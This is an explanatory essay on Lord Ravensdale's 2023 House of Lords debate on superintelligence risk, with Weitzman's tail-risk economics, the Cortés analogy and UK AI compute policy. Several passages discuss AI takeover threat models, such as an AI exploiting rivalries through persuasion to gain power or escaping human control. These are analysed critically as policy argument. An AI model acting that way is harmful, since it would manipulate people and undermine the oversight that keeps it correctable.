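# Lord Ravensdale on superintelligence risk in the House of Lords

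## Who Lord Ravensdale is and what he has said about AI in Parliament

Daniel Mosley, the 4th Baron Ravensdale, is a British nuclear engineer who sits in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. He is a crossbencher, so he belongs to no party group. On 24 July 2023 he opened and closed a Lords debate on advanced artificial intelligence, in which he asked the government to take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. He has also backed a campaign by ControlAI, a group that lobbies for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

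Ravensdale used "superintelligence" to mean something that "far exceeds human intellectual capabilities in every area". Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he did not use in 2023, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, so an AGI could fall well short of superintelligence. He also spoke of existential risk without defining it. The term normally covers human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, but not usually mass unemployment, however severe.

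### An engineer with a hereditary seat

Ravensdale comes from Nottingham and has a master's degree in aerospace engineering from the University of Sheffield, according to the profile *Lord Ravensdale*. He joined the engineering consultancy Atkins, now AtkinsRéalis, as a systems engineer in 2006, becoming a project manager in 2011 and a project director in 2015. Marketing Nottingham's *The Lord Ravensdale* lists his expertise as nuclear safety and the design of systems for pressurised water reactors, the most common type of nuclear power reactor. He was still a project director at the time of the AI debate, but by the summer of 2025 he was introducing himself in the chamber as a chief engineer.

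None of this is AI research, but he told one story from work in his opening speech, which Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces from Hansard, the official record of debates. Several years earlier, one of his projects involved moving the complete design of a nuclear reactor, hundreds of thousands of documents, from an old computer system to a new one. The first plan was for eight graduate engineers to copy everything by hand. Instead, some of the firm's young engineers wrote a program that used the graphical interface as a person would. It finished the job in months and, by his account, saved hundreds of thousands of pounds and thousands of hours.

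From his description, this was fairly ordinary automation, and he added that industry was only starting to combine such tools with machine learning. The story explains why he is comfortable with computers taking over clerical work. It has little bearing on whether superintelligence is possible, a question on which he spoke as an informed generalist.

Lord Ravensdale entered Parliament by a route unusual even for the Lords, a by-election in which only hereditary peers could stand. Until 1999, almost anyone who inherited a peerage could sit in the Lords. The House of Lords Act 1999 ended that right but made an exception for 92 hereditary members, and when one of them died or retired, a by-election filled the seat. For most of the seats, only the remaining hereditary members of the same group could vote, so a crossbench vacancy had at most a few dozen eligible voters.

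Ravensdale inherited his title from his grandfather, the novelist Nicholas Mosley, in 2017. He stood for a seat in 2018 and lost, then won one in March 2019 with 18 of the 28 votes. In his manifesto he described himself as a chartered engineer and a "political independent", with experience of defence and nuclear programmes and some expertise in digital transformation. At 36, he became the youngest member of the House.

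Willie Sullivan, senior director of the Electoral Reform Society (2019), which campaigns for changes to how Britain votes, called the contest "a mockery of democracy" and pointed out that the average by-election for the House of Commons draws about a thousand times as many votes. A fellow peer took the opposite view in a debate on planning in June 2025, saying Ravensdale showed how the hereditary system could bring in "comparatively youthful expertise of a non-partisan nature". The extract appears in Westminster Brief's *Lord Ravensdale*, an online archive of proceedings. Sullivan's objection is a fair one about how the seat was filled, but it does not help much in deciding whether Ravensdale is right about AI.

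The House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 removed the remaining hereditary members, including Lord Ravensdale. UK Parliament's *Lord Ravensdale* dates his hereditary membership from 3 April 2019 to 29 April 2026. On 12 May the government announced, in *Political Peerages May 2026* (2026), that the King intended to give life peerages to 26 of the departing members, Ravensdale among them. He became Baron Ravensdale of Little Eaton on 12 June, about six weeks after his hereditary membership ended. Brooke (2026), a contributor to an online forum on the peerage, noted his return to the Lords website the same day in *Hereditary Peers given Life Peerages, 2026*. He still sits and votes under the name Lord Ravensdale.

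### The debate of 24 July 2023

AI had quickly become a political subject in Britain. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous amount of existing writing. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined several hundred researchers and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

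The British government already had a fairly relaxed plan by then. In a White Paper of March 2023, it asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. The plan created no new legal duties. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety in the autumn.

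ChatGPT and the extinction statement both lay behind Ravensdale's reasons for wanting a debate, though he named neither. He said that language models were advancing fast, that some could probably pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse in writing well enough for a human judge to mistake it for a person, and that questions about existential risk had returned with them. He also thought the timing was good because events had partly overtaken the White Paper, ministers seemed to be rethinking parts of it, and the Lords had a chance to influence what came next.

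Lord Ravensdale opened the debate by telling the House that crossbenchers had put forward a number of submissions on the subject, and he named Baroness Kidron, Lord Harries and Lord Patel. He did not explain why he was the one to open it. The debate is evidence of interest among crossbenchers generally, but the arguments in the opening speech are Ravensdale's own, and nothing in his remarks suggests that Kidron, Harries or Patel had endorsed them.

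The peers debated a motion to take note of "the ongoing development of advanced artificial intelligence", the risks that come with it, and possible approaches to regulation in Britain and abroad. A motion of this kind lets the Lords discuss a subject without deciding anything or committing the government to act. The member who moves it speaks first, others follow, a minister answers for the government, and the mover gets a short reply at the end. The House then normally agrees the motion without a vote, as it did here.

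Such a debate can oblige a minister to respond on the public record to people who know the field. UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) describes it as a general debate in which members use their experience to draw the government's attention to concerns. The speakers included the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, the Conservative Lord Holmes of Richmond, and Labour's science spokesperson, Lord Bassam. Their concerns went beyond superintelligence. Lord Londesborough, another crossbencher, feared that AI would leave a few technology giants with huge market shares and further skew the distribution of wealth.

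Viscount Camrose, the Minister for AI and Intellectual Property, replied for the government. He was also a hereditary peer, and returned with a life peerage on the same day as Ravensdale. He defended the White Paper as "proportionate, outcomes-focused and adaptable" and promised protections for the public that would not hold businesses back. This restated the March policy. Ravensdale nonetheless said in closing that the debate had achieved exactly what he had hoped for, though his stated hope was only to bring a wide range of expertise to bear on the question.

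On 4 September 2023, six weeks after the AI debate, Ravensdale moved an amendment to the Levelling-up and Regeneration Bill to create climate change duties in the planning system. The government opposed it and lost by 182 votes to 172 (UK Parliament, *Levelling-up and Regeneration Bill*, 2023). An amendment is a stronger procedure than a debate because it puts words into a bill, and ministers then have to accept them, negotiate over them or get the Commons to remove them. Ravensdale has used amendments repeatedly on energy and planning. He had no bill to amend in the AI debate, which is partly why he asked for an AI bill.

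In his two speeches, he argued that society should spend money now to guard against tail risks, which are unlikely outcomes that would cause very large harm. He wanted a public research body for AI like the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with unusual independence and whose founding Act he had helped to shape. He also asked for more compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and for the White Paper's principles to be made binding through an Act of Parliament. He closed by discussing agreement between nations.

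### The rest of his parliamentary record

Those two speeches may well be all he has said at length about AI in Parliament, but the evidence for this is several partial lists with gaps between them.

The broadest measure is a count of his debates by government department. As of early 2026, Parallel Parliament listed only one debate for Ravensdale under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the one he opened. That department is responsible for most AI policy, so the figure is fairly strong evidence. But it would miss a debate that another ministry answered, such as one on AI in weapons or in schools.

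Peers have debated AI several times since, and four occasions stand out as ones where he might have been expected to speak:

- **22 March 2024.** The House gave a second reading, the main debate on a bill's purpose, to Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. UK Parliament had 21 names on its list of speakers. Five were crossbenchers, Baroness Kidron among them. Ravensdale was not on it.
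- **21 November 2024.** No speakers' list settles this one. The debate does not appear among his science department debates, which suggests that he took no part if that department answered it.
- **8 January 2026.** Westminster Brief has no entry for him on this date, or on any other between 10 December and 20 January.
- **29 January 2026.** He was at work in the Lords that day, but on something else. Both Westminster Brief and Parallel Parliament have him in committee on the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill, speaking to an amendment of his own.

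Westminster Brief's archive links Lord Ravensdale to 26 sessions between May 2025 and April 2026, none with AI in its title. Ten concern the Planning and Infrastructure Bill, five the devolution bill and four the Sustainable Aviation Fuel Bill. Most of the others deal with nuclear power, batteries, methane or armoured vehicles. A search by title would miss a passing remark about AI in a debate on electricity supply, though it would probably find a speech about superintelligence. The larger gap is that the archive has nothing on him before 13 May 2025. For the nearly two years between the AI debate and that date, the department count is the main check on what he said in the chamber, including in oral questions.

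Ravensdale often uses written questions, which let peers press ministers without needing debating time. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Ravensdale* lists his questions from September 2024 onwards, and a later Parallel Parliament list runs to January 2026. He asked about Russian nuclear fuel, medical isotopes, heat pumps, the Midlands Rail Hub and americium, a metal from used reactor fuel that can power spacecraft. Neither list includes a question about AI, but neither covers the period before September 2024. He had not introduced a bill of his own, on AI or any other subject.

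The only evidence available since his return as a life peer is his voting record. UK Parliament's *Lord Ravensdale* shows him voting again from 9 September 2026. His closest vote to the subject was on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 26 October, when his side lost by 95 votes to 165. The record does not give the question at issue, and it would be a stretch to count this as a vote on AI. No speech of his on AI since June 2026 has been found, but the lists of his speeches all stop before then.

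His one post with an obvious connection to new technology was vice-chair of the board of the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, whose staff brief both Houses on research evidence. He held it from 23 October 2024 until he lost his hereditary seat. The office covers all of science, so the post shows a general interest in scientific advice rather than a particular interest in AI. In December 2025 his roles in parliamentary groups were on other subjects, as an officer of the group on nuclear energy and a member of those on fusion, engineering and apprenticeships. The government's case for his life peerage, in *Citations for peerages May 26* (2026), is based on his engineering career, his amendments on climate and clean fuel, and a special inquiry into social mobility that he had proposed, and does not mention AI.

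## Why he thinks superintelligence must be taken seriously

Ravensdale made his case in a few minutes of his opening speech, which Parallel Parliament (2023) gives in full. He argued that AI already brings large benefits and will bring more, and that it may also lead to superintelligence. He thought the worst outcomes would be bad enough to justify spending money now, even if they are unlikely, and that AI is moving too fast for governments to wait and see. He presented superintelligence and its dangers as possibilities, speaking of the "potential emergence" of a superintelligence and of trouble that might come "one day in the coming decades".

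### Benefits, and the step to superintelligence

As an example of the benefits, he gave the program that moved a reactor's design records between computer systems. He compared it with the pin factory in Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, where dividing a job into small repeated tasks raises output enormously but makes the work dreary. He expected AI to take over the dreary tasks, leaving people happier and with more valuable work.

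That is probably right about the engineers, who were spared months of copying. Other peers were less sure that it was right about everyone else. Baroness Primarolo, a Labour member, said such visions were far from the experience of people earning £10.50 an hour at Amazon in Coventry, who work to targets they can never know. Lord Londesborough recalled similar hopes for the digital revolution. He said the economy grew by an average of 1.8% a year in the decade before the pandemic, and innovation and better working practices accounted for only 0.1 percentage points of that.

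Ravensdale gave the least support for the step from useful software to superintelligence. He pointed to the Turing test and to "massive increases in digital compute". But conversing like a person is a long way from exceeding people "in every area", and he did not explain how more compute would close the gap. Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, said that OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.3 billion more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than its predecessor, and that GPT-3, a year later, added another 173 billion. These figures measure the size of the models, which is only a rough guide to what they can do.

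"In every area" is also a demanding test. In a Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026), the crossbencher Lord Tarassenko preferred Google DeepMind's five-level scale. Its first level is "emerging" AI, which he compared to an unskilled human. A graded scale suits a discussion of risk better, since an AI that far surpassed people at hacking or persuasion could do enormous damage even if it were mediocre at much else.

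Ravensdale also did not explain why a superintelligence would be dangerous. He referred to "AI safety problems" without describing one. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, came closer to an explanation when he told the House that two decades of effort had produced no significant progress on alignment and control, meaning how to make an AI pursue the goals people intend and how to stop it if it does not.

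### The argument from climate economics

He borrowed the third premise from Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who argued that the case for cutting emissions rests heavily on the small chance of ruinous warming. Ravensdale called the argument "very elegant" and applied it to AI in a single sentence, so the details have to come from Weitzman.

Economists usually judge a risk by its expected loss, which they calculate by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Very bad outcomes are normally so improbable that they hardly affect the total. Whether that holds depends on how quickly probabilities fall compared with how quickly damages rise, which *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) describes as a race. The invented figures below show two such races, both starting with a 1 in 100 chance of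 a disaster that kills a million people.

| Deaths | Probability if each step is 10 times less likely | Expected deaths | Probability if each step is 100 times less likely | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10 |

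Suppose each step up in severity means ten times as many deaths. If each step is also ten times less likely than the one before, it adds the same 10,000 expected deaths, and the total would grow without limit if there were no ceiling on the harm. If each step is instead a hundred times less likely, the total levels off at about 11,111. The smallest disaster accounts for nine-tenths of that, so a planner could ignore the extremes without much error.

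Weitzman thought the extremes often matter because people have to estimate probabilities from limited experience. If outcomes follow a bell curve, extreme ones are very rare. But when nobody knows how wide the curve is, forecasters must allow for the chance that it is wider than it looks. Their forecasts then have what statisticians call a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are more probable than a bell curve would imply.

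His climate figures show how much the choice of curve can matter. He fitted a fat-tailed curve and a bell curve to the same central estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed curve gave a 1.4% chance of 10°C or more, while the bell curve gave a chance of less than one in a million. Evidence about the middle of the range could not show which curve was right.

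Weitzman turned this into what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If the tails are fat enough and people are sufficiently averse to risk, the expected loss is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's replies

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist whose own models favoured a more gradual climate policy, thought the theorem led to implausible conclusions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, people ought to pay this however small the chance of impact, even if it were one in a number with a million zeros. Societies do not behave like this, and Nordhaus saw no reason why they should. He also noted that a fat tail alone does not make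 the loss infinite. Both halves of the table have fat tails in the technical sense, but the total grows without limit in only one of them.

Weitzman replied that infinity was "a side show". Capping the possible harm removes it, but the answer then depends on the size of the cap. Deaths in the table cannot exceed the world's population of about eight billion, so the total stops growing at around 50,000. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent would set a far higher cap.

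Nordhaus then used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records to derive an upper bound of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. He also examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. They were surprisingly common, but the worst were too rare for the theorem to apply unless people are more averse to risk than they normally appear to be. Weitzman had already argued, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), that even with a limit on temperature, the loss of welfare could be as large as the value of civilisation.

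They also disagreed about waiting. Nordhaus hoped that people could learn more and correct course later. Weitzman answered that after a century with no emissions, roughly 70% of the excess carbon dioxide would still be in the air. When Nordhaus warned that taking every such catastrophe seriously would leave everyone in "a sea of anxiety", Weitzman replied that there were only about half a dozen serious candidates, each of which might deserve its own rough estimate.

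Nordhaus and Weitzman ended up closer than their exchange suggests. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus agreed that tail events need careful attention and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman conceded that fat tails favour stronger action but do not establish how much stronger. A modelling exercise, *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011), found that welfare estimates depend strongly on the tails, though the weight given to the future can also matter.

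### Whether the argument carries over to AI

Ravensdale had more support from Weitzman than he may have known. Weitzman's list of possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", alongside pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation. But Weitzman did not think the other catastrophes on his list were nearly as critical as climate change, a judgment he called "little more than raw intuition". He gave reasons in only two cases, genetically modified crops and asteroids, and said the relevance of the theorem had to be decided case by case.

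There is much less evidence about AI. Weitzman could draw on 22 published studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and there is no series of smaller AI disasters from which to estimate how quickly the likelihood falls as the size increases. By Weitzman's reasoning, this ignorance is a reason to expect a fat tail. Nordhaus's checks are also unavailable, because AI has no equivalent of the ice cores. Yet the same ignorance means that either half of the table could be correct.

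Weitzman also had an answer to that. If two equally credible advisers disagree about whether to insure your house against fire, you should buy the insurance, because an uninsured fire would cost far more than the premium. This is a good argument for spending something on the risk from superintelligence, but it does not show how much to spend. Ravensdale asked only that the country "invest appropriately".

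He would also need to show that the spending works. Nordhaus pointed out that even a terrible asteroid makes no difference to policy if nothing can deflect it. Weitzman added that a proposed remedy may have a fat tail of its own. An example would be a public laboratory that advanced AI's capabilities faster than its safety.

Just before citing Weitzman, Ravensdale said that we live in a "radically uncertain world", a phrase he credited to Lord King, the former governor of the Bank of England, and the economist John Kay. King and Kay use it for situations in which they think people should not pretend to know the probabilities. This creates another, smaller tension in the speech, because Weitzman's theorem relies on probabilities. The two views are easier to reconcile on policy, since Weitzman also distrusted precise answers about catastrophes.

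The fourth premise, speed, changes the argument more than Ravensdale acknowledged. He contrasted AI with climate change, whose full effects will take decades or centuries to appear. But Weitzman thought waiting was dangerous because the climate responds slowly, so nobody can quickly undo the damage once it is obvious. A company can withdraw an AI model in an afternoon if it still controls the model and its customers can manage without it. Speed rules out waiting only if the harm arrives before people have learned enough to prevent it and is then hard to reverse. Ravensdale asserted the first condition and turned to history for the second.

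### Cortés and the Aztecs

Ravensdale said that no event in history really matches what AI could unleash, but that the fate of the Aztecs is instructive. In his telling, they had lived for "many thousands of years" without significant change from one year to the next. Then Hernán Cortés's ships arrived in 1519, and "within months" a few hundred men had conquered an empire of millions.

Much of this is wrong. The Aztecs founded their capital, Tenochtitlan, in about 1325, and the three-city alliance that ruled the empire formed in 1428. The empire was therefore less than a century old when Cortés landed, and it had been expanding for most of that time. Civilisation in the region goes back thousands of years, but cities and states rose and collapsed over that time. The sails were not a complete surprise either, because Spanish ships had explored the same coast the year before.

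The conquest took more than two years. Cortés landed in the spring of 1519 and entered Tenochtitlan peacefully that November. The Aztecs drove him out in the summer of 1520, inflicting heavy losses, and the city fell only in August 1521, after a long siege. By then he had Spanish reinforcements and, far more important, tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had long fought and never subdued. Smallpox had reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argued against the idea that a handful of exceptional Spaniards brought down the empire by themselves.

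Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a more careful version of the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He argued that small forces have occasionally conquered huge regions with only a modest lead in technology and cunning and little initial knowledge of the place. He concluded that a takeover by an AI with a small share of the world's resources is less implausible than many people assume. Readers, including Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI forecasting, objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo then added a caveat that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

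A narrower point than Ravensdale's still holds, and it is useful. The Spaniards did not have to overpower millions of people, because they could exploit existing quarrels and recruit one side against the other. The Tlaxcalans, for example, had sensible reasons of their own for helping Cortés. An AI that was good at persuasion or bargaining might do something similar among rival companies or governments, well before it surpassed people in every area.

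The precedent is weak evidence of how likely this is. People remember Cortés because he won. Another conquistador, Pánfilo de Narváez, marched inland in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and four survived. The Spaniards also arrived from outside with aims of their own, while AI systems run on machines that people build, power and can usually switch off. The conquest of Mexico is no evidence about whether an AI would develop its own aims, which is again the question of alignment.

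### The disagreement in the chamber

Ravensdale conceded in his opening speech that there had been "much hyperbole" about AI risk. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, spoke next and warned that scaremongering about the future must not distract from present opportunities and risks. She also worried about "overmighty tech firms releasing technologies they cannot control".

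Lord Rees of Ludlow, an astronomer, is harder to dismiss as complacent because he helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He said talk of human extinction "may be scaremongering", but he thought the misuse or failure of AI could threaten society on the scale of a pandemic. He worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about dependence on networks whose failure could bring down the electricity grid, GPS or the internet, with breakdowns spreading around the world. This fear fits Weitzman's argument because it is also about a tail risk, but it suggests spending more on backups and repairs than on controlling a superintelligence.

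The sociologist Lord Giddens, a Labour peer, did "not wholly agree" that generative AI was an existential threat. He argued that science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. If he is right, a brilliant machine would still need laboratories, funding and people willing to cooperate. That might slow it down, but it would be less of an obstacle to an AI that can persuade people to help. Lord St John of Bletso, a crossbencher, saw no existential threat while developers concentrated on narrow AI, and called general AI "a theoretical concept". Chandos thought the risk should not be lightly dismissed.

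Fairfax went much further than Ravensdale, devoting almost his whole speech to the possible extinction of humanity. He reported that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought AI might be able to disempower humanity within five to 20 years, and asked whether peers would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. He said those who called this scaremongering were "transparently just talking their own commercial and corporate book". That may be true of some executives, but it is a poor answer to Rees and Giddens, whose reasons had nothing to do with profit.

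Ravensdale closed by saying that Fairfax's point had reminded him of a conversation with his eight-year-old, who had told him, "We should stop inventing it, Daddy. I think we would be all right". He suggested that people should sometimes reflect on the wisdom of children. He was not endorsing a ban, since he looked forward to an AI bill in the same speech. Hansard records no reply from him to Stowell's warning, Giddens's doubts or Rees's ranking of the dangers.

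### The committee's three-year judgement

Stowell's committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, in February 2024. The committee put the likelihood of existential risks above zero, but thought it almost certain that they would not materialise within three years and highly likely that they would not within ten. It wanted the government to monitor these risks without losing sight of more immediate problems. Lord Strasburger criticised the report when the Lords debated it on 21 November 2024.

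The committee's assessment is less reassuring than it sounds. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of 80 to 90%. If the committee used the phrase that way, which it may not have, it allowed a 10 to 20% chance of an existential risk materialising within a decade. On Weitzman's reasoning, a chance of that size would justify a very large premium. The estimate is also compatible with Ravensdale's view, since he had spoken of decades.

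The three-year forecast runs until February 2027 and looks likely to hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts led by Bengio, broadly supported it. The panel judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely escape was. The British government was more guarded. In a January 2026 answer to the Lords, reproduced by Westminster Brief, it said that the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it were both matters of debate. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was looking for possible pathways to it.

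Fairfax gave a timescale for the danger, which neither assessment had done, in a debate he had secured that same month. According to Westminster Brief, he feared that Britain might have "only, say, five years" to protect itself, a much shorter time than the "coming decades" Ravensdale had spoken of in 2023.

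## His proposals for research, computing power and legal duties

Ravensdale based his proposals on the claim that governments "cannot effectively regulate something that they do not adequately understand". He doubted that ministers, or anyone else in the chamber, had a fully worked-out plan for regulating AI. He argued that Britain should therefore do its own AI research and develop the rules as it learned, because research and regulation were "different sides of the same coin".

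The claim is sensible but a little too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Medicines regulators can approve drugs that nobody fully understands because the manufacturer has to run trials and show that they are safe. Lord Rees similarly wanted new AI algorithms to be tested thoroughly before wide release. The government could require this without running a laboratory, but it would still need staff who knew which tests to ask for and could tell when a company had set itself an easy one. In 2023 it had very few such staff.

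Lord Harries, a former Bishop of Oxford, praised the speech but disagreed with it about research and regulation, which he thought should stay close together but were "in fact separate functions". He offered as a model the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research, and of which he had once been a member. A group of leading scientists there watches for developments around the world and reports to a committee, which considers the legal and ethical questions. Harries wanted a central body to do this for AI and alert the existing regulators in each field. He did not think it needed to be a regulator yet.

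The history of nuclear power, Ravensdale's own industry, is a reason to side with Harries. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress broke it up, partly because critics thought the promotion had weakened the regulation. Ravensdale hoped his research body would give Britain "a unique competitive advantage", and a body with that job would face similar pressure to weaken safety rules. But he and Harries may disagree less than it seems, because Ravensdale never said that the researchers should enforce anything, and he asked separately for stronger powers for regulators.

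### A research agency outside government departments

Ravensdale thought that folding this work into a government department or a traditional public research organisation was "simply not going to work". He suggested either setting up a new agency on the same lines as ARIA, which he called ARIA-AI, or giving ARIA itself more money and a focus on AI.

Parliament created ARIA through an Act of 2022 and modelled it loosely on DARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for early work on the internet. The government promised it £800 million. Its programme directors choose what to fund, ministers have little say over individual projects, and everyone involved expects many of them to fail. The Act also exempted ARIA from freedom of information law.

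Ravensdale called it a great privilege to have helped shape the Act, though he did not say how. He recalled that peers had argued at length in committee about whether to give ARIA a set purpose, as DARPA and ARPA-E, the American energy research agency, have. The government wanted ARIA to choose its own goals. He acknowledged that ARIA-AI would reopen that argument. An agency told to work on AI could still choose its methods, but it could not switch to a subject it considered more important. The exemption from freedom of information would also be harder to defend for a body that helped write safety rules than for one that awards research grants.

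He compared his idea to the "national laboratory" for AI that Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and Lord Hague, a former Conservative leader, had proposed in a report the month before. Their laboratory, Sentinel, would research and test safe AI and supply the expertise for a British regulator and, they hoped, an international one. Much like Ravensdale, they argued that nobody yet knew how to control advanced AI, so regulators and researchers would have to work unusually closely.

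No government set up ARIA-AI. Britain got a body closer to the national laboratory, and it developed inside a government department. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which already existed when Ravensdale spoke, and he wanted the new research body to work with it. The government had announced the taskforce in April 2023 and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair in June. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a sharper focus on crime and national security.

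His prediction about departments looks mistaken. In October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the Institute had more than 100 technical specialists and that they were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ravensdale could fairly answer that the Institute was never an ordinary part of Whitehall. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, the sort of new arrangement Ravensdale had asked for, though it lacked ARIA's legal independence.

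ARIA took up AI safety of its own accord. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to find out whether mathematical proofs can guarantee that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director that August. The programme's budget is about 7% of ARIA's original £800 million, a modest share for what Ravensdale called "exactly the sort of high-risk, high-reward technology" ARIA should invest in.

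### The exascale calculation

Ravensdale wanted the country to either commit fully to AI or "not press on with it at all". This is hard to reconcile with his argument from tail risks, which justifies paying for some insurance even when full cover is unattainable. He used two figures to show how much full commitment would cost.

One of his proposals concerned computing power. The government hoped to reach exascale computing (10^18 calculations a second) by 2026. Ravensdale welcomed this but said it would let "the entire British state" train only one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI did. The four-year gap is correct, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. He left out several things that determine whether "only one" is correct.

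OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations, based on leaked details. According to the leaks, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and used about 280 billion parameters at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, which gives a total of about 2.2 × 10^25.

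At 10^18 operations a second, 2 × 10^25 operations take 20 million seconds, or 231 days. But chips are idle for much of a training run while data arrives from memory or other chips, and 40% of the theoretical maximum speed is a good result. At that rate, the run takes 579 days.

Numerical precision matters more and has the opposite effect. "Exascale" conventionally refers to calculations on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Simulations of weather or aircraft often need that accuracy. AI training can use 16-bit numbers for most of its calculations, and modern chips may process those ten times as fast.

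| Theoretical speed | Share achieved | Time to train a GPT-4-scale model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 a second | 100% | 231 days |
| 10^18 a second | 40% | 579 days |
| 10^19 a second | 100% | 23 days |
| 10^19 a second | 40% | 58 days |

The bottom row is the most realistic for a machine that is exascale in the usual sense. It could train about six such models a year if it were used for nothing else. Ravensdale's figure therefore understated what the machine could do, although one model a year would be about right if AI researchers had a sixth of its time.

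Britain reached this scale without an exascale machine. In October 2023 Viscount Camrose told the Lords that the government had confirmed the purchase of a supercomputer in Bristol, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The machine, Isambard-AI, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It falls well short of exascale on 64-bit numbers, but its theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers is more than 5 × 10^18 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it could train a model like GPT-4 in under four months.

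By then GPT-4 was a poor target. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released that same month, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4. The machine in the bottom row would need four years to train it. Ravensdale's arithmetic was rough, but he was right that the government's plan would leave the state far behind the companies.

He also said DeepMind had an annual budget of about £1 billion before Google acquired it, which is wrong. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and until then the company had raised only tens of millions from investors. Its accounts don't show costs of around £1 billion a year until about 2021. He may have been thinking of April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. If so, his comparison still holds, because a single company laboratory was spending more in a year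 than the government had set aside in total for new AI and exascale computers.

### The minister's answer and the Edinburgh machine

Ravensdale asked the minister what plans the government had to scale up its ambitions. Camrose replied that it had earmarked £900 million for exascale computing and the AI Research Resource, a group of machines for researchers to share (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He also cited £100 million in initial funding for the taskforce and £2.5 billion spent on AI since 2014. He did not mention ARIA, and none of this answered the question. The £900 million dated from March and was meant to pay for the machine that Ravensdale had just called too small.

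The exchange was entirely about public computing power. Ravensdale's two speeches contain no proposal to license or cap private companies' computers. Lord Skidelsky, an economic historian on the crossbenches, said that afternoon that regulating access to computational power was among the proposals of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and called the whole list "very sensible and very difficult". Ravensdale did not take up this idea in his closing speech. More computing power for the state might help it to understand and test AI, but would not slow a company building a superintelligence.

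The exascale machine in the plan he thought too small was to go to Edinburgh, but in August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled it, saying that the Conservatives had never set aside the money. Labour changed its mind ten months later and promised £750 million, as Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025) reported. EPCC, the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, finished the frame of the building in September 2026. EPCC (2026) wrote in its autumn newsletter that it expected to announce a supplier in early 2027 and start the service in the first quarter of 2028.

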